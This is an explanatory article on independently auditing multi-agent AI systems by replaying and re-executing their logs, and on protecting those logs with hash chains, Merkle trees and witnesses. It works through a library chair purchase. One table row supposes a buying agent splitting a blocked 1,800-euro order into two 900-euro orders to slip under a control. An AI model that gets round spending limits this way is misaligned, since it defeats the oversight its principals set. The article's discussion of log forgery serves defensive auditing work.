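# Public auditing of multi-agent systems by independent recomputation

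## What it means to recompute an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or paying an invoice, and surrounding software carries them out. A multi-agent system is made up of several agents that hand tasks and messages to one another. Its log records, in time order, what each agent received, produced and did. In public auditing by independent recomputation, an outsider uses published data from the log to work out again what each agent did and whether the rules permitted it, then compares the result with the record.

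The method is for people who have no reason to trust the operator, the party that runs the agents and normally keeps their log. Most of the work on language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it is in preprints, and several of the measurements come from people testing tools they built.

### A purchase by three agents

Suppose a town library needs 30 chairs and leaves the purchase to three agents. The planning agent reads the librarian's request and splits it into tasks. The price-checking agent asks suppliers A, B and C for quotes and gets 41, 44 and 52 euros a chair. The buying agent reads the quotes and orders 30 chairs from A for 1,230 euros. Under the library's published purchasing rule, an agent must order from a supplier on the approved list, have three quotes on file, and get staff approval to spend more than 1,500 euros. A resident wants to check the whole run, from the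 request to the order.

Each step of the run is a computation:

action = F(weights, settings, prompt and memory, tool results, random seed)

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. The software then uses a random-number generator to pick among the likely tokens. The random seed is the generator's starting value, and the same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers. The settings include the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. The prompt contains the agent's instructions, and the memory contains what it carries over from earlier steps. For the buying agent, these include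 the price-checker's message, so one agent's output is part of another's input. The tool results are what outside programs sent back, in this case the three quotes.

If those five arguments were complete, anyone who had them could recompute the action. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) similarly describes the next state of an ordinary process as a function of its present state and input, then explains why this assumption fails for language models. Rounding effects and the way a server groups requests into batches can change the output even under settings meant to prevent variation, so in practice F also depends on hidden arguments beyond those five.

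A log can also lack the visible inputs. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) checks recorded decisions against six preconditions for replaying them. Four correspond closely to the arguments of F: the exact model version, the full input context, the seed or sampling settings, and a description of the tools and their side effects. The other two concern the controls around the agent, namely what the monitoring system could see and which permissions and policies were in force. The paper then rates the replay of each decision as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists what is missing.

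### Four checks that often share one name

The resident can run four different checks on the chair order. Authors often use "replay" for more than one of them, so readers can easily think a system guarantees more than it does.

The integrity check shows that nobody has altered the record since the operator fixed it. It uses a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the data that in practice changes whenever the data change, and a digital signature, which is a value made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm who signed the data and that the data have not changed since. The resident hashes the published log, compares the result with the hash the library released on the day of the order, and verifies the signature. A match shows that the quote of 41 euros was in the file that day, but not that the quote was genuine. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi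 Ardebili (2026), the developer of the experimental recording system it describes, concedes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check detects it.

Replay rebuilds the states of a run from its log, using the recorded model and tool outputs. In the method described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the software hashes each complete request to the model, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions, and stores the response under that hash. During replay, the program runs again, and whenever it produces a request with a known hash, it receives the stored response instead of making a new model call. *PACE* (2026) also reuses stored model outputs and counts a replay as successful only if every deterministic field matches. It reports new model calls separately, as a non-deterministic replication.

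Replay can fail even when the log is intact. Suppose the library's log contains the price-checker's request to supplier C but not the supplier's answer. Every hash matches, but the replay stops at that request. Tool responses also caused problems in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests. None of the ten scenarios made a live model call during replay, but only two of ten tool-using workloads ran to the end, because the software could not yet substitute stored tool responses.

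Re-execution runs the model again on the logged inputs and compares the new output with the recorded one. It can detect a false record that replay misses. Suppose the buying agent chose supplier B, but an employee typed A into the log before anyone hashed it. Replay does not run the model, so it produces a consistent run that ends with an order from A. Re-execution returns B, which does not match the log.

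An honest log can produce the same mismatch. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded executions of agents on two synthetic office tasks, data repair and compliance. On the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. Those trials used the provider's default temperature, so some variation was to be expected. GPT-OSS 20B ran locally with temperature zero and a fixed seed, but its decision still varied on 14% of the compliance cases over eight trials. Under the same local settings, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its decisions and tool calls on all 50 compliance cases.

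Such figures depend on the number of trials. If independent trials give one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k trials all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, or 73% for three trials and about 43% for eight. Khatchadourian also repeated whole runs, in which an early difference can change every later step. An observer can stop differences from carrying over between steps by feeding each step its logged inputs, but the hidden arguments of F can still cause differences within a step.

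The rule check tests whether a published rule permitted the recorded action. Suppose the library had removed supplier A from the approved list a month earlier. Even if the model, rerun on the same inputs, chose A again token for token, the order would still have been forbidden. A rule check finds this without running a model, since it needs only the order, the quotes, the list and any staff approval. Under the definition in *Faramesh* (2026), a complete authorisation record lets someone decide again whether an action was permissible without access to the agent's reasoning or any live system. The software in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) recomputes the policy and risk results from stored inputs and flags missing evidence, a changed policy or a materially different risk score.

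Re-execution is still needed alongside the rule check. If A and B are both on the approved list, the altered order passes the rule check, and only re-execution has a chance of exposing it. Mandl and colleagues come close to treating the rule check as enough. They argue that the better test is whether a difference between two runs affects something the process depends on, not whether the outputs are identical. For instance, two differently written programs can both meet the same requirement. This is a good argument for an operator who wants sound results, but a weaker one for a resident who suspects that the employee, and not the agent, chose the supplier.

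A record that passes all four checks can still be wrong about the world. For example, Supplier A might have sent a false quote, which the log recorded accurately. *Proof of Execution* (2026) therefore limits its replay theorem to internal consistency under the recorded context, and its guarantee excludes any non-deterministic input that was not recorded.

### Who checks, and what they can see

The library can and should run all four checks itself, but its verdict will not convince anyone who doubts the library. An observer is anyone who checks without relying on the operator's word. An appointed auditor is an observer with privileged access who might read the full log, including staff names and confidential discounts, while the resident has only what the library publishes.

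Observable data omits some things no matter who examines it. The system Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes records the model calls, tool calls, file changes and approvals that cross the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. It does not record the computation inside the model. The model's explanation of a choice is another output and is not guaranteed to describe what produced the choice.

If the library uses a hosted model, which it reaches only through a provider's service, it lacks the weights too and is no better able to re-execute than the resident. *NovaFabric* (2026), another description of the same recording system, does not promise exact replay of remote model calls, because providers' models change over time, so sending the same prompt next month is a new experiment. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that commercial services hide the working state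 their servers keep for text the model has already read, so an outsider cannot directly check that a rollback removed it.

### The five conditions of *Auditable Agents*

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit of agents needs and distinguishes three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence and judging it.

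They then write the verdict of an audit as a tuple V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c its context, ν the finding of "comply" or "violate", r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. Each slot requires one condition, and the chair order could fail any of them:

| Condition | Question for the auditor | A failure in the chair order |
|---|---|---|
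| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a call to the ordering tool without quantity or price |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | A control blocked an order for 1,800 euros, the agent split it into two orders of 900, and the log omits the blocked attempt |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle compliance? | The log lacks the approved list as it stood that day |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The order appears under the buying agent, with no link to the planning agent that had already named the supplier |
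| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues' treatment of missing data is the most useful part of their work for recomputation. A rule check can return "undecidable" as well as "comply" or "violate". They prove a small proposition: if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, the check returns "undecidable", however many other events the operator recorded. The proposition is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it means that whoever designs the log format decides what outsiders can ever check.

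One scale for log integrity has four levels: no protection, append-only storage, entries chained by hashes, and signed entries. A signature covers only the period after signing, so it cannot repair an earlier gap.

Nian and colleagues derive the five conditions from the five slots, but they chose the slots themselves and acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness. A system counts as auditable when its scores pass a set of thresholds, and they give no guidance on where to set them. All their supporting experiments use their own tools, and none is a complete audit of a deployed system. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "at most 1,500 euros", which excludes rules like "get good value for the town".

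Public recomputation is stricter than the five conditions because it requires running the model again and letting outsiders hold the evidence. A library could meet all five conditions without doing either, by keeping a log that only its appointed auditor may read.

### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have long recorded executions to find bugs. Oppitz (2003), in *A Particular Bug Trap*, proposed recording whole desktop computers by running them inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and logging every unpredictable event, such as user input or an interrupt. *Building Resilient Cloud Over Unreliable Commodity Infrastructure* (2012) explains why this slows the computer little: predictable instructions give the same result when they run again, so the log needs only the unpredictable events. It cites an earlier tool with a slowdown as low as 5%. Researchers in distributed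 systems used the technique to check machines run by other people. Haeberlen (2009), in *A Case for the Accountable Cloud*, observed that a customer and a cloud provider can hardly hold each other responsible without solid evidence. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, followed PeerReview, a system in which machines audit one another's logs, and let one party check another's log of network traffic against a reference copy of the software. Haeberlen (2010) demonstrated this on cheating in the computer game Counterstrike. The idea that a stranger can do the checking comes from verifiable elections, in which anyone may confirm that the count is right without learning how anyone voted.

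An engineer can put a language model's output in either category of the older scheme. The engineer can treat it as an unpredictable event and log it for the observer to replay, or treat it as a predictable calculation that the observer can run again, provided somebody has made the calculation repeatable.

### Openness, privacy and computing cost

Re-executing the buying agent requires everything that goes into F, which is a reason to publish prompts, memories, tool results and weights. A library would want to withhold much of this. *Chronicle* (2026) warns that passwords and personal details can be recorded along with the prompts and tool calls, so its software removes sensitive values before saving anything. But if the library publishes the buying agent's prompt with a placeholder instead of the librarian's name, the resident gives the model a different input from the original, and a different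 answer no longer proves anything. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-minimisation law such as the EU's GDPR, and leave open which privacy techniques would keep a record good enough for an audit.

Recording adds little delay. In Nian and colleagues' tests of their own tool, checking and logging a tool call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds they give as typical for a model's response. Re-execution takes roughly as much computation as the original model calls, and every observer has to repeat it on hardware large enough for the model. Checking a random sample of steps reduces the computation but misses some bad steps. Cryptographic proofs could let the library convince the resident while keeping its prompts secret, but producing them takes far more computation than running the model once.

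## What the log must contain

An observer can recompute a step only if the log holds everything that could differ between runs. The recorder in *Chronicle* saves the input and output at boundaries, the points where such variation can enter because the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. This is enough as long as the output depends only on the recorded input. A price function that also reads a database breaks that condition. So does any call the developer forgot to mark, because it runs live during the replay and isn't checked.

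For the library's chair order, the list looks like this:

| What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each model output | Replay stops at the first model call, and re-execution has nothing to compare its result with |
| Sampling settings and seed | The model draws differently and picks supplier B, so an honest record looks false |
| Clock readings, random values and new identifiers | The quotes expire at 17:00, so code replayed in the evening rejects all three |
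| Tool and web responses, including errors | Replay has no quotes to read, or it contacts the suppliers again and places a second order |
| Memory edits and context compaction | The observer rebuilds a prompt with text that the agent no longer had |
| Versions of the model, prompts and software | A newer parser reads "1.230" as one euro and 23 cents instead of 1,230 euros |
| Order of events | The quotes enter the prompt in a different order, so the model answers a different prompt |

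Existing recorders miss some of what the log must contain. In its September 2026 evaluation, *NovaFabric* captured every expected model call but, on average, only 65% of the kinds of evidence its ten test scenarios required. It also lets the agent continue when the recorder fails, for instance because the disk is full. That is sensible for an operator who wants the task finished, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. The *NovaFabric* report of October 2026 describes a file that counts dropped records, so an observer can at least learn that some are missing.

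### Settings and versions

Software between the developer and the model can change or drop the settings the developer asks for. Khatchadourian recommends logging both the requested settings and the ones that reach the model.

The log should record each model's version as well as its name, since a provider can change the weights without changing the name. *PACE* uses separate fields for the provider, the model and the model's revision. It also identifies the exact source code, the packaged software environment, the seed and, by hash, the policy settings. An observer who finds a mismatch needs this detail to rule out innocent causes. For example, if the library updated its parser the day after the order, the resident can learn only from a version field that the agent used a different parser.

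Mandl and colleagues propose a similar list for regulated software development: the starting state, the path of the run, the results of the checks and the accepted end state, together with the prompt, model version, settings, tool configuration and permissions. Their aim is to trace why a process accepted a result, not to reproduce the model's output.

The name of *NovaFabric*'s "exact" replay mode can also mislead, because the mode runs no model. It reports whether the record contains a fixed software environment and a seed for every call. If the record has both, exact repetition is worth attempting, but it may still fail.

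### A link is not a record of a page

Suppose the price-checking agent reads supplier A's price on a web page, and the log keeps only the link. The page showed 41 euros on the day of the order but shows 46 a week later. A resident who follows the link then finds that supplier B is the cheapest at 44, so the agent's choice of A appears wrong. The page's content can also depend on the visitor's country and whether they have logged in. Even if the page stays the same, it usually differs from what the model received, because the agent's software usually converts the page to plain text first and may cut it short.

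The log therefore needs the exact text that entered the prompt. Keeping the raw response as well lets an observer check the conversion. A hash of the page can confirm that a copy is the right one, but nobody can recover the text from it. At its ordinary recording level, *NovaFabric* keeps only the hashes of results from several kinds of tool call, so replay cannot return those results to the program. Screenshots are harder still. A command's output can often be produced again, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that nobody can fetch a past state of a changing screen. A stored copy also doesn't show that the text came from supplier A's server, which takes a separate kind of proof.

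Stored responses help only while the agent makes the same tool calls as in the original run. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, which calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen tool responses, and notes that a controlled replay needs a rule for calls with no stored response. For a public check, the safest rule is to stop and report the mismatch, because letting the call go through could place a real order for 30 more chairs. To prevent this, *NovaFabric* sorts unmatched calls by what they can change and refuses those that the person running the replay has not allowed.

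### Memory and shortened context

Long runs produce more text than fits in a prompt, so the software around the agent replaces older messages with a summary or a placeholder, a process called context compaction. A language model often writes the summary, so compaction is another step whose result can vary. Compaction also loses information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test suite on which compaction software kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set.

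The log must contain the original messages, the summary and a note of which messages the summary replaced. Suppose the librarian wrote "no armrests" at the start, and the summary left it out. If the log contains the whole conversation but not the summary, the resident reruns the buying agent with the instruction in its prompt, gets a different order and suspects forgery. If the log contains only the summary, the rerun matches, but the resident never learns that the software dropped the instruction. With both texts, a program can compare the names and numbers in the summary with those in the original messages. Detecting a constraint that the summary reworded or made vague requires another model call, whose prompt and output must also be logged.

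Memory that persists between runs needs the same treatment. Software may merge several old entries into a new one, and the new entry can carry more authority than its sources. In work that the same paper reviews, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the source's restrictions on how it could be used. An entry that began as "supplier A says it is on the approved list" could become "supplier A is on the approved list". The log should therefore record who or what wrote each entry, which passages it came from and which older entries it replaced.

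A model's output can depend on more than the full prompt, because the server also keeps a working state for text the model has already read, known as the KV cache. If the agent abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier point, the cache may still hold results from the abandoned part. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit in which these leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was absent from the request. In such cases, an observer who reran the logged prompt on a clean server would get a different answer and be unable to see why. The paper proposes logging an identifier for the server's cache, or a warning that the provider does not reveal it.

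The two Google engineers who wrote the paper also measured how much each group of fields contributes. They built a recorder and ran it on 240 synthetic runs, half of them with planted faults of six kinds. With full records, tracing backwards from the failure found the right step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. This fell to 48.3% without the links between passages and their sources, to 65.0% without the identifiers for approvals and caches, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after record of rewriting. With only a log of tool calls, it was 16.7%. The engineers chose both the faults and the fields, so the drops depend on their mix of faults, and an operator cannot use them to predict which gap will matter most in practice.

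### The order of events

A log can contain every event and still not determine the run. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, solves the basic problem for robots, whose picture of their surroundings changes with each observation. The software numbers every state and rebuilds the next one by applying an update:

S_{r+1} = F(S_r, u), allowed only if u names r as the state it builds on

If update 7 is missing, the replay stops at update 8, which refers to a state that does not exist. If somebody swaps the two, the numbers no longer match. In Li's own tests, the software reproduced the exact final state in all 103 simulated robot recordings. The software assumes a single writer, so it does not determine which write came first when two agents write at the same moment.

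*Chronicle* uses a weaker test. When the program reaches a model call for the third time, the software returns the third stored response, and it raises an error if the program makes more or fewer calls than the log contains. The test does not detect a change in the order of calls if the counts stay the same, and *Chronicle* does not record tool calls that run in parallel. The price-checking agent would naturally request its three quotes in parallel, and the answers could enter the buying agent's prompt in whatever order they arrived.

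Counting network records can overstate the number of model calls, because one request can leave several records if the software retries it or receives the answer in pieces. For this reason, the count of model calls in older *NovaFabric* records is double the true number. Newer versions give all the pieces of one call a shared identifier.

### Storing outputs or storing inputs

With these fields, an operator can build the log to support either replay or re-execution of a step, such as the buying agent's choice of a supplier.

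In the stored-output design, which serves replay, the resident starts the agent's program from the logged starting state. When the program reaches the model call, it receives "order from A" from the log and continues. At the end, the resident compares the rebuilt order with the recorded one. The resident needs no model or special hardware.

The stored-input design supports re-execution. The software saves everything the model received, along with the settings, the seed and a hash of the weights. The resident loads the same weights and runs the model on the saved input. The log must also hold the original outputs so that the resident can compare them with the new ones.

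The difference in what these designs can detect follows from what each one tests. Write s for the starting state, q_i for the i-th request to the model, r_i for the recorded response and g for the ordinary code that builds requests. Leaving tool responses aside, replay tests whether

q_i = g(s, r_1, …, r_{i−1})

holds at every step. The condition ties each request to the responses before it, but it places no limit on the response r_i itself. An operator who wants another history can write any response at step i, run the code forward to obtain the requests that would have followed, supply responses to those as well, and publish the result. It passes replay because the operator built it with the same code that the resident uses to check it. Replay does catch a careless forger, for example an employee who changes the model's answer from B to A but leaves the recorded order to B in place.

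Re-execution adds a second test:

r_i = M(q_i, weights, settings, seed)

Here M is the model's computation. The response must now follow from the request, so an invented response fails unless it matches what the model would have produced. But an operator who picks the seed can still select among the model's possible responses. If the model chooses supplier A on one seed in ten, the operator can try seeds until A comes up, which takes ten attempts on average, and then log a genuine execution. To prevent this, the library would have to fix the seed before it knows the prompt, or derive it from a public number that it cannot influence. Neither test covers tool responses, because neither M nor g produces them.

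A good stored-output log already contains most of what a stored-input log needs. An observer can rebuild each prompt from the starting state, the responses and the program. Adding the settings, the seed and the version fields takes little extra space. It is harder to provide what the observer needs outside the log, which is the weights and a way to run them that gives the same result, because small rounding differences can change the result.

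### ActiveGraph

The purest example of the stored-output design is ActiveGraph, which Yohei Nakajima of the investment firm Untapped Capital presented in *The Log is the Agent* in May 2026. ActiveGraph treats the log as the primary copy and computes its working state by applying the logged events in order. Most agent software stores its state separately and writes a log as a secondary record. Each event in ActiveGraph has an identifier, a type, its contents, the name of whatever produced it, a time and, if another event triggered it, a pointer to that event. Pieces of code called behaviours run when a matching change appears. They may call a model or a tool, and they add their results to the log as new events.

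ActiveGraph normalises each model request into a standard form before hashing it. Otherwise, a harmless difference such as the order of two fields could change the hash, and the software would fail to find the stored response. ActiveGraph identifies a tool call by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. A sample request in the paper is labelled "deterministic" and has a temperature of zero. The label describes only the settings, and the promise of identical results covers only the replay of an existing log.

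Even that promise holds only if developers follow certain rules when they write behaviours, and nothing checks the rules at that stage. A behaviour must take the time from the event that triggered it, not from the clock, and new identifiers from a generator that gives the same sequence on every replay. It must not draw its own random numbers or depend on shared data that changes between calls. It must reach files and networks only through the logged tools.

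An observer can detect violations later by using strict replay, which runs the behaviours again and compares each new event with the recorded one. Permissive replay, the default when the software loads a run, only emits the recorded events again. Suppose a behaviour stamps each order with the computer's current date. The library places its order on 3 March, and the resident replays the log on 10 March. In permissive replay the order still carries 3 March, so nothing seems wrong, but in strict replay the new order carries 10 March, and the software stops with an error that identifies the first event to differ.

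A clean strict replay does not quite prove that the run is reproducible, although Nakajima says it does. If a behaviour reads the clock only to check whether it is before 17:00, and both the run and the replay take place in the morning, no event differs and the fault goes unnoticed. Repeating the replay with the clock set to several times would be a better test. Strict replay also uses stored model responses, so, like any other replay, it cannot detect an invented response.

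Permissive replay has another drawback for outsiders. If a request has no stored response, perhaps because somebody edited a prompt, the software calls the live model and adds the answer to the new run. This helps a developer test a change, but it would leave a resident with a mixture of old and new answers. *NovaFabric* is stricter by default in the replay mode that reruns the program. It reports a failure when a call has no stored response. It also reports a failure when a stored response is left over at the end, because the log could contain a call the program never made.

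Nakajima demonstrated ActiveGraph on a set of tasks that involved researching three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two executions gave byte-for-byte identical logs. Both used responses prepared in advance, so the match shows only that the code around the model is deterministic. The paper leaves some practical problems open. ActiveGraph saves no intermediate states, so checking a run of a million events means replaying all of them. It is also unclear how to order events when several agents write at once, and changing the event format makes old logs harder to read.

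### Evidence that an observer can find

A complete log is of little use to an observer who cannot find things in it. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested this on QuantHarness, their own system in which agents turn a written request into a stock-trading strategy and test it on past prices. They had the language model GPT-5.5 audit 44 run records, covering 30 tasks, with each record presented in three forms. The organised form had descriptive file names, links between related files and an index by type of evidence. The flat form had the same file contents under numbered names. The last form contained only the finished strategy and the final summaries.

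The auditor had 12 lookups per record. It had to find 12 or 13 items, such as the test report and the approved code. An item counted only if the auditor returned both its correct location and its hash. The evidence it retrieved then had to be enough to replay the validation and the price test.

| Form of the record | Evidence recovered | Records replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised | 100% | 44 of 44 |
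| Flat | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The zero for the flat form is partly a result of the test's design. Only the organised form let the auditor fetch several types of evidence in one lookup, so the result depended on the search tool and the 12-lookup limit as much as on the labels. A resident with a script could eventually find everything in the flat files, because nothing is missing from them. The final files lack the intermediate steps, so searching them for longer would not help.

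The half of the replay that reruns the validation and the price test also required all ten of its files, and the auditor never found all ten in the flat form. As a rough illustration, someone who finds each file with an independent probability of 0.432 finds all ten about once in 4,400 attempts. In six flat records, the auditor did collect enough to rebuild the other half, which concerns whether the system should have let the strategy through.

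QuantHarness also shows that a replay can re-execute only part of a run. Mao and colleagues reran the price test from its inputs, which would have exposed a false test result. But they took the Judge's verdict from the log instead of rerunning the Judge, the agent that reviews each finished strategy. If somebody had invented that verdict, all 44 replays could still have succeeded.

### How much space it takes

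Storage is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because agents send mostly the same text again at every step. Take a run of 200 steps in which the model reads 20,000 tokens each time, at 4 bytes a token. Storing every prompt whole takes

200 × 20,000 × 4 bytes = 16 MB

If only 500 tokens are new at each step, the log can store those and refer to the rest by hash:

200 × 500 × 4 bytes = 0.4 MB

The references also take some space. A prompt of 20,000 tokens consists of 40 passages of 500 tokens, and a common type of hash is 32 bytes long. Listing all 40 hashes at every step would add 0.26 MB. Logging only the changes, such as one passage added and one dropped, takes less space, about 0.013 MB. If the first prompt is already full, its 20,000 tokens add another 0.08 MB, bringing the total to roughly 0.5 MB. An operator with a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte a day instead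 of 16 terabytes.

To rebuild the prompt at step 150, an observer has to apply all the earlier changes or start from a saved copy. If the operator loses a passage, no one can re-execute the steps that used it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore requires operators to keep any message that fed into an agent's memory for as long as that memory exists.

The fields about each event are small by comparison, averaging 524 bytes per record in that paper and about 634 in Li's. A thousand records take about half a megabyte if they only point to text, but hundreds of megabytes or more if the log has to keep full screenshots. The paper suggests storing cropped regions, or only the differences between one screenshot and the next.

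## Protecting the log against its own keeper

The library keeps the log that a resident would use to check on the library, so it can cheat by editing or deleting an entry later, showing different logs to different people, or never writing the entry at all. Hashes and signatures expose changes if someone outside the library holds a copy of the original value, and outsiders can detect differing logs by comparing their copies. No cryptographic seal can reveal that the library never wrote an entry.

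### A chain that its keeper can rebuild

Suppose the log of another purchase has seven entries. Entry 5 records that a control blocked an order for 1,800 euros. Entries 6 and 7 record two orders of 900 euros each, which passed because each was under the 1,500-euro limit. An administrator wants to delete entry 5.

In a hash chain, each hash covers both an entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

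H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which has a 32-byte output, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The newest hash is the head of the chain, and it depends on every entry so far. If the administrator deletes entry 5 and changes nothing else, the resident computes H(h_4, entry_6) and finds that it does not match the stored h_6. The same test detects an edited entry or two entries in the wrong order.

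Like the model requests in ActiveGraph, the log entries need a standard form before they are hashed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype agent log that uses a binary format with strict rules for field order and number encoding.

A more careful administrator can get past the chain. The hash function is public, so whoever controls the file can compute new values for everything after the deletion:

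h′_5 = H(h_4, entry_6)

h′_6 = H(h′_5, entry_7)

The result is an internally consistent chain of six entries. If the entries have sequence numbers, the administrator changes those too. A laptop can rebuild a chain of a million short entries in seconds.

Only a copy held outside the library exposes the deletion. A resident who saved h_7 on the day of the purchase can see that it is missing from the new chain. A resident who saved only h_4 would notice nothing, because the first four entries have not changed. An outside copy of a head therefore protects only the entries up to that point.

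If the library also signs each head, a hacker or an employee without the key can still rebuild the chain but cannot sign the result. The library holds the key, so it can still rebuild the chain and sign it. For the resident, the signature is mainly useful as evidence, because a signed h_7 proves that the library once vouched for a different history.

The highest level on Nian and colleagues' four-level integrity scale is signed entries, so an operator could still rewrite a log that reaches it. Even the lower levels are uncommon, since only two of the agent-auditing approaches they surveyed offered any record that shows tampering.

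### Proving one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the head of the chain, the resident needs every later entry as well. For a million entries of 500 bytes, that is up to half a gigabyte, most of it about purchases unrelated to the resident's question.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. That last hash is the Merkle root. With eight entries, write L_5 for the hash of entry 5, N_56 for the hash of L_5 and L_6, and so on. To prove that entry 5 is in the tree, the library sends the entry and three hashes: L_6, N_78 and N_1234. The resident then computes

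L_5 = H(entry_5)

N_56 = H(L_5, L_6)

N_5678 = H(N_56, N_78)

root = H(N_1234, N_5678)

and compares the result with the published root. To pass off an entry that is not in the tree, the library would need two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256.

The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and a tree of N entries has log₂ N levels. Proving that one entry is among about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576) therefore takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes, and doubling the number of entries adds another 32.

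The tree also allows a short proof that a log has only grown. Suppose the resident kept N_1234, which was the root when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the library sends N_5678, and the resident checks that H(N_1234, N_5678) equals the new root. If the library had altered any of the first four entries, it could not find a value that passes this check. Most pairs of sizes need more than one hash, but about 20 are enough for a million entries.

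In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach built a log around these two kinds of proof and called it a history tree. They assumed that the log's keeper might be dishonest and that outsiders would keep asking the keeper for proofs. Nian and colleagues credit this work as the cryptographic foundation for their condition on evidence integrity.

### Different logs for different people

This helps only if the resident has a root that the library cannot take back. The usual method is to publish a checkpoint, a signed statement of the number of entries, the root and the time. But if the checkpoint appears only on the library's website, the server can send the town's auditor the root of the full log and the resident the root of a log without the blocked order. Both logs have valid signatures and proofs, so the auditor and the resident can discover this split view only by comparing checkpoints.

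Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013 by Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, had to guard against the same attack. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority, and authorities have sometimes issued certificates to impostors. Certificate Transparency uses public logs, built on Merkle trees, in which the owner of a web address can look for certificates that somebody else obtained for it. A dishonest log operator could still hide a false certificate from the owner while showing it to the victim's browser.

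Witnesses make a split view much harder to create. A witness is a party outside the operator's control, perhaps a university or a local newspaper, that remembers the last checkpoint it signed. When the library presents a new checkpoint, the witness signs it only after verifying a proof that no earlier entries were changed or removed. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, and it stores little more than a root hash and an entry count for each log. Residents reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

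The number of signatures a checkpoint needs depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If each checkpoint needs signatures from t of n witnesses, any two valid checkpoints share at least 2t − n signers. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so a split view requires every shared signer to cheat. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one corrupt witness can be enough to allow a split view. Requiring four signatures raises the minimum to three corrupt witnesses, but then the library cannot publish a new checkpoint when two witnesses are offline.

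Witnesses don't protect entries written since the last checkpoint. If the library publishes a checkpoint once a day, it has up to a day to see how a purchase turned out and rewrite the record. It might also postpone a checkpoint when something has gone wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own system and conclude that somebody has to monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly. A fixed schedule helps because anyone can then notice a missing checkpoint.

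### Entries nobody wrote

Suppose two libraries publish identical logs, with the same roots and witness signatures. The first library's log is complete. The second library's agent also tried to place an order for 1,800 euros, but a control blocked it and the software never logged the attempt. Any check that uses only the published data gives the same result for both libraries, so no such check can prove that a log is complete, however strong the cryptography is.

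Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their system. The system links its batches of entries, so an observer can notice when a whole batch is missing, but an action that bypassed the recorder leaves no gap in the log.

To find omissions in a log, an observer has to check it against evidence from elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that every party keep its own records: the user records the request, the agent records its actions, and the outside service records what it carried out. They reason that an agent's record of itself may be useful for monitoring but cannot settle a dispute for a third party. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The request went through the user's agent, a booking agency's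 agent and an airline's agent, and without linked records the user cannot tell which was at fault.

For the library, a supplier's record of an order would show that the log had left it out, unless the supplier helped hide the omission. Supplier records would not show that the blocked attempt was missing from the log, because no supplier received that order.

Another approach is to make the action depend on its log entry. Under Certificate Transparency, major browsers reject certificates that lack signed promises of inclusion from recognised logs. Suppliers could likewise refuse any order without a receipt from a witnessed log. This seems the most promising remedy for orders and payments, which always have a recipient, but it doesn't protect steps that stay inside the library.

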